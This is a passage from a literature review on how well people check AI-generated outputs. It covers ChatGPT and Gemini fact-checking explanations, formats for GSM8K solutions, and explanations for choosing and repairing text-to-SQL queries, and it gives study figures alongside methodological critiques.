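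A model's own explanation can make people less accurate at checking a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who checked claims using retrieved passages with people who used explanations written by ChatGPT. People were most accurate when they had a correct explanation, but they did worse than guessing when the explanation was wrong. Accuracy with passages alone differed much less between these two sets of claims. People who read explanations spent about as long on a claim when the explanation was wrong as when it was right. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, but some of those quotations or the reasoning around them were wrong.

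In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the evidence from the argument more carefully. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Paid online workers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

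Search results with quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy overall. They raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, people with quotations did about as well as people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help.

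The quotations are supporting facts, and the reasoning resembles an inference chain. This suggests that people check better when they see the evidence and have to draw the conclusion themselves. It doesn't show that chains are bad explanations, because Jain and colleagues always showed the verdict along with the reasoning in the versions that caused over-reliance.

In a later round, quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. By then, people who worked without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, probably through practice.

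### Checking worked solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied step-by-step solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They analyzed results from 125 undergraduates. Each student used one of four formats to judge ten solutions, nine of which contained an error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistake in converting units.

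| Format | Judged correctly (%) | Faulty step located (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both kinds of accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another in error detection. No pairwise difference in time was significant either. The students found the pseudo-code most engaging but were most satisfied with the graph.

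A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, more than any group's average. The students didn't know this, but the first column therefore mostly reflects how readily they called solutions wrong and hardly measures false alarms. The second column is better evidence because guessing the right step is much harder.

Unlike plain text, the interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarized the key numbers, gave each variable its own color and had playback buttons. Any of these features could explain their advantage over plain text. Comparing interactive text with interactive pseudo-code is fairer because they share most of these features, and their results were nearly the same. So there is little evidence that writing a solution as code helps people find errors in it.

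The pseudo-code also wasn't executed. A language model had converted each solution, including its error, into lines that looked like code, and students could step through them. For the bakery problem, the display could show 93 + 39 = 142. An interpreter would have returned 132, so running the program would remove this kind of error, but it wouldn't correct a wrong plus or minus sign. The study therefore doesn't show how well people find the errors that remain when a machine does the arithmetic.

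In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for GPT-5's solutions to problems from GSM8K, HotpotQA and a collection of logic and language puzzles. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted errors into some of the solutions. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in all six formats. The table gives percentages.

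| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 |
| Simple step-by-step text | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| The same, with a vote among several attempts | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| A general template, then its application | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

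People liked plans and decompositions, but they checked answers best with simple step-by-step text, which they also rated highest for trust and ease of understanding. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, the largest group chose decomposition into smaller questions, the format with the most false alarms.

The gap between preference and performance is smaller than it looks, since the difference between 26% and 22% is two people. Each format had only about 25 correct solutions that people could wrongly flag as errors, so the lowest and highest false-alarm rates probably represent two and five false alarms. The formats differed much more in how well people located errors. People did far better with simple text than with a plan or a template, but the series of smaller questions came close to simple text, so breaking a problem down doesn't always make errors hard to find.

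Lim and colleagues inserted errors into only two of their six formats on HotpotQA, the smaller questions and the template, so the HotpotQA results can't show which format is best for multi-hop questions. For the other four, the figures for locating errors come entirely from the arithmetic problems and puzzles. None of the six formats was a program.

### Choosing the right database query

Berant and colleagues tested whether people without technical training can recognize a correct query. They gave 35 online workers 20 questions each about Wikipedia tables. For each question, the worker saw seven candidate queries, each with an English description and its cell-based provenance highlighted in the table. The worker had to pick the correct query or reply that none was correct.

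One question was about the last year in which a football team played in the USL A-League. In substance, two of the candidates had these descriptions:

- the latest year among the rows where the league is the USL A-League
- the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the Open Cup column

Both queries return 2004, so a worker can't use the answer to choose between them. But anyone who reads the descriptions can see that the second query has nothing to do with the league. Non-experts who saw only the formal queries couldn't identify the right ones.

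With the explanations, workers made the right choice 78.4% of the time. The parser's first choice was correct for 37.1% of the questions, and the workers' choices raised this to 44.6%. Using the parser's first choice whenever a worker rejected all seven candidates raised it further, to 48.7%. No method of choosing could have exceeded 56%, because the other 44% of questions had no correct candidate.

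A correct candidate query was available in 392 of the 700 judgements, and workers picked it 312 times, or 80%. In the other 308 cases they should have replied "none", and the overall success rate implies that they did so about 237 times. They therefore accepted a wrong query in roughly 23% of the cases where all seven were wrong. This rate isn't comparable with the 47% over-reliance that Goyal and colleagues found, because their participants judged one answer at a time instead of comparing seven queries, and the questions and people were also different.

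Highlighting the cells saved time. In a separate comparison, ten workers had descriptions and highlights, and ten had only descriptions. The groups were equally accurate, but workers with highlights took an average of 16.2 minutes for 20 questions, while those without took 24.7. The medians were closer, at 16.6 and 20.7 minutes, and in groups this small a few slow workers can raise the average considerably.

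The workers' choices also helped train a better parser. Berant and colleagues collected queries for 1,650 training questions, keeping only those that at least two of three workers marked correct. A parser trained on these queries chose the right query for 49.8% of test questions, compared with 41.8% for one trained on the same questions with only their answers.

A description of a query can help people find an error only if it includes the part that is wrong. Fan and colleagues report that their system, CycleSQL, failed when asked to count the friends of a student named Kyle. The friendship table has one column for a student and another for that student's friend. The correct query searches for Kyle in the first column, but the system's query searched the second, so it counted the students who list Kyle as a friend. CycleSQL gave both queries the same description, so readers could not have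 found the mistake from it. In their user study, 14 of 20 computer science students found CycleSQL's explanations easier to understand than GPT-3.5's. The students only rated the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they could have caught an error.

### Repairing a query

*Speak to your Parser* (2020) describes a system that lets people correct errors as well as find them. It translates a question into SQL, explains the query in words and shows the result. The user can then reply with a correction in ordinary language. The paper argues that this is often feasible because most mistakes SQL parsers made at the time were minor.

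*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets users edit the explanation itself. In the clinic example, a user could change a step that counts X-rays into one that counts each patient once, and the system would revise the SQL. The researchers report that the system performed better than several existing approaches on multiple datasets and in a study with 24 users.

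According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), earlier work found that interactive repair tools gave no significant gain in accuracy or speed over editing the SQL query by hand. The paper calls the work of comparing a query with the question the "verification burden". Showing people the query lets them do this work, but it doesn't make the query more likely to be right.

Whether such tools help seems to depend on who uses them. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that explanations and examples were more useful to non-experts, while experts could usually find and fix errors without them. Users of a chatbot that suggested new queries without explaining them had a lot of checking to do. Understanding an error isn't always enough to fix it. *SQLucid* (2024) describes earlier research in which people became frustrated when they couldn't correct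 a query, and concludes that non-experts need more flexible ways to guide the system.

### Facts and programs on the same questions

A short literature search found no study in which people look for errors in the same answers using either supporting facts or an executed program. The closest is by Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*. They used statements about Wikipedia tables, which a system must judge true or false, and compared the explanations from four systems. Three of them bear on the difference between facts and programs:

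- **A single SQL command** that produces the verdict.
- **Selected facts**, shown as a smaller table with relevant cells highlighted and some facts that the system has verified with SQL. A language model then gives the verdict.
- **Executed steps**, described in words, with the cells that each step used highlighted. Each step is a simple SQL command, and the last one normally returns the verdict.

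In the study, 32 computer science students saw the explanations without the verdicts and predicted each system's verdict. They were right 83.7% of the time with the single SQL command, 86.5% with the selected facts and 93.0% with the executed steps. The version with executed steps omitted the SQL itself because SQL had tended to overwhelm users.

This is good evidence that people can follow a program described in small steps, but predicting a system's answer is easier than judging whether it is right. If the steps don't match the statement's meaning, a student who follows them will predict the system's wrong verdict and score a point. The task also favors executed steps because they produce the verdict, whereas a language model may reach a verdict that people wouldn't expect from the selected facts.

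Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the explanations help to catch wrong verdicts, but they used language models instead of people. GPT-4o judged 56.0% of verdicts correctly with the single SQL command, 71.0% with the selected facts and 72.9% with the executed steps. The gap between the last two was about 21 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and less than one point with Llama 3.1. On a second set of table questions, GPT-4 did slightly better with the selected facts. These results don't show which kind of explanation would help people more.

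Berant and colleagues' comparison of workers with and without highlights comes closer in one respect, because its workers were trying to find the right query. The highlighted cells are a form of supporting facts, and adding them to a description of the program made people faster but no more accurate. However, no group saw the highlighted cells alone. A direct test would need such a group and a mix of right and wrong answers. Some wrong answers would need to come from false data and others from misread questions, since a reader may be able to find one kind of error and not the other.
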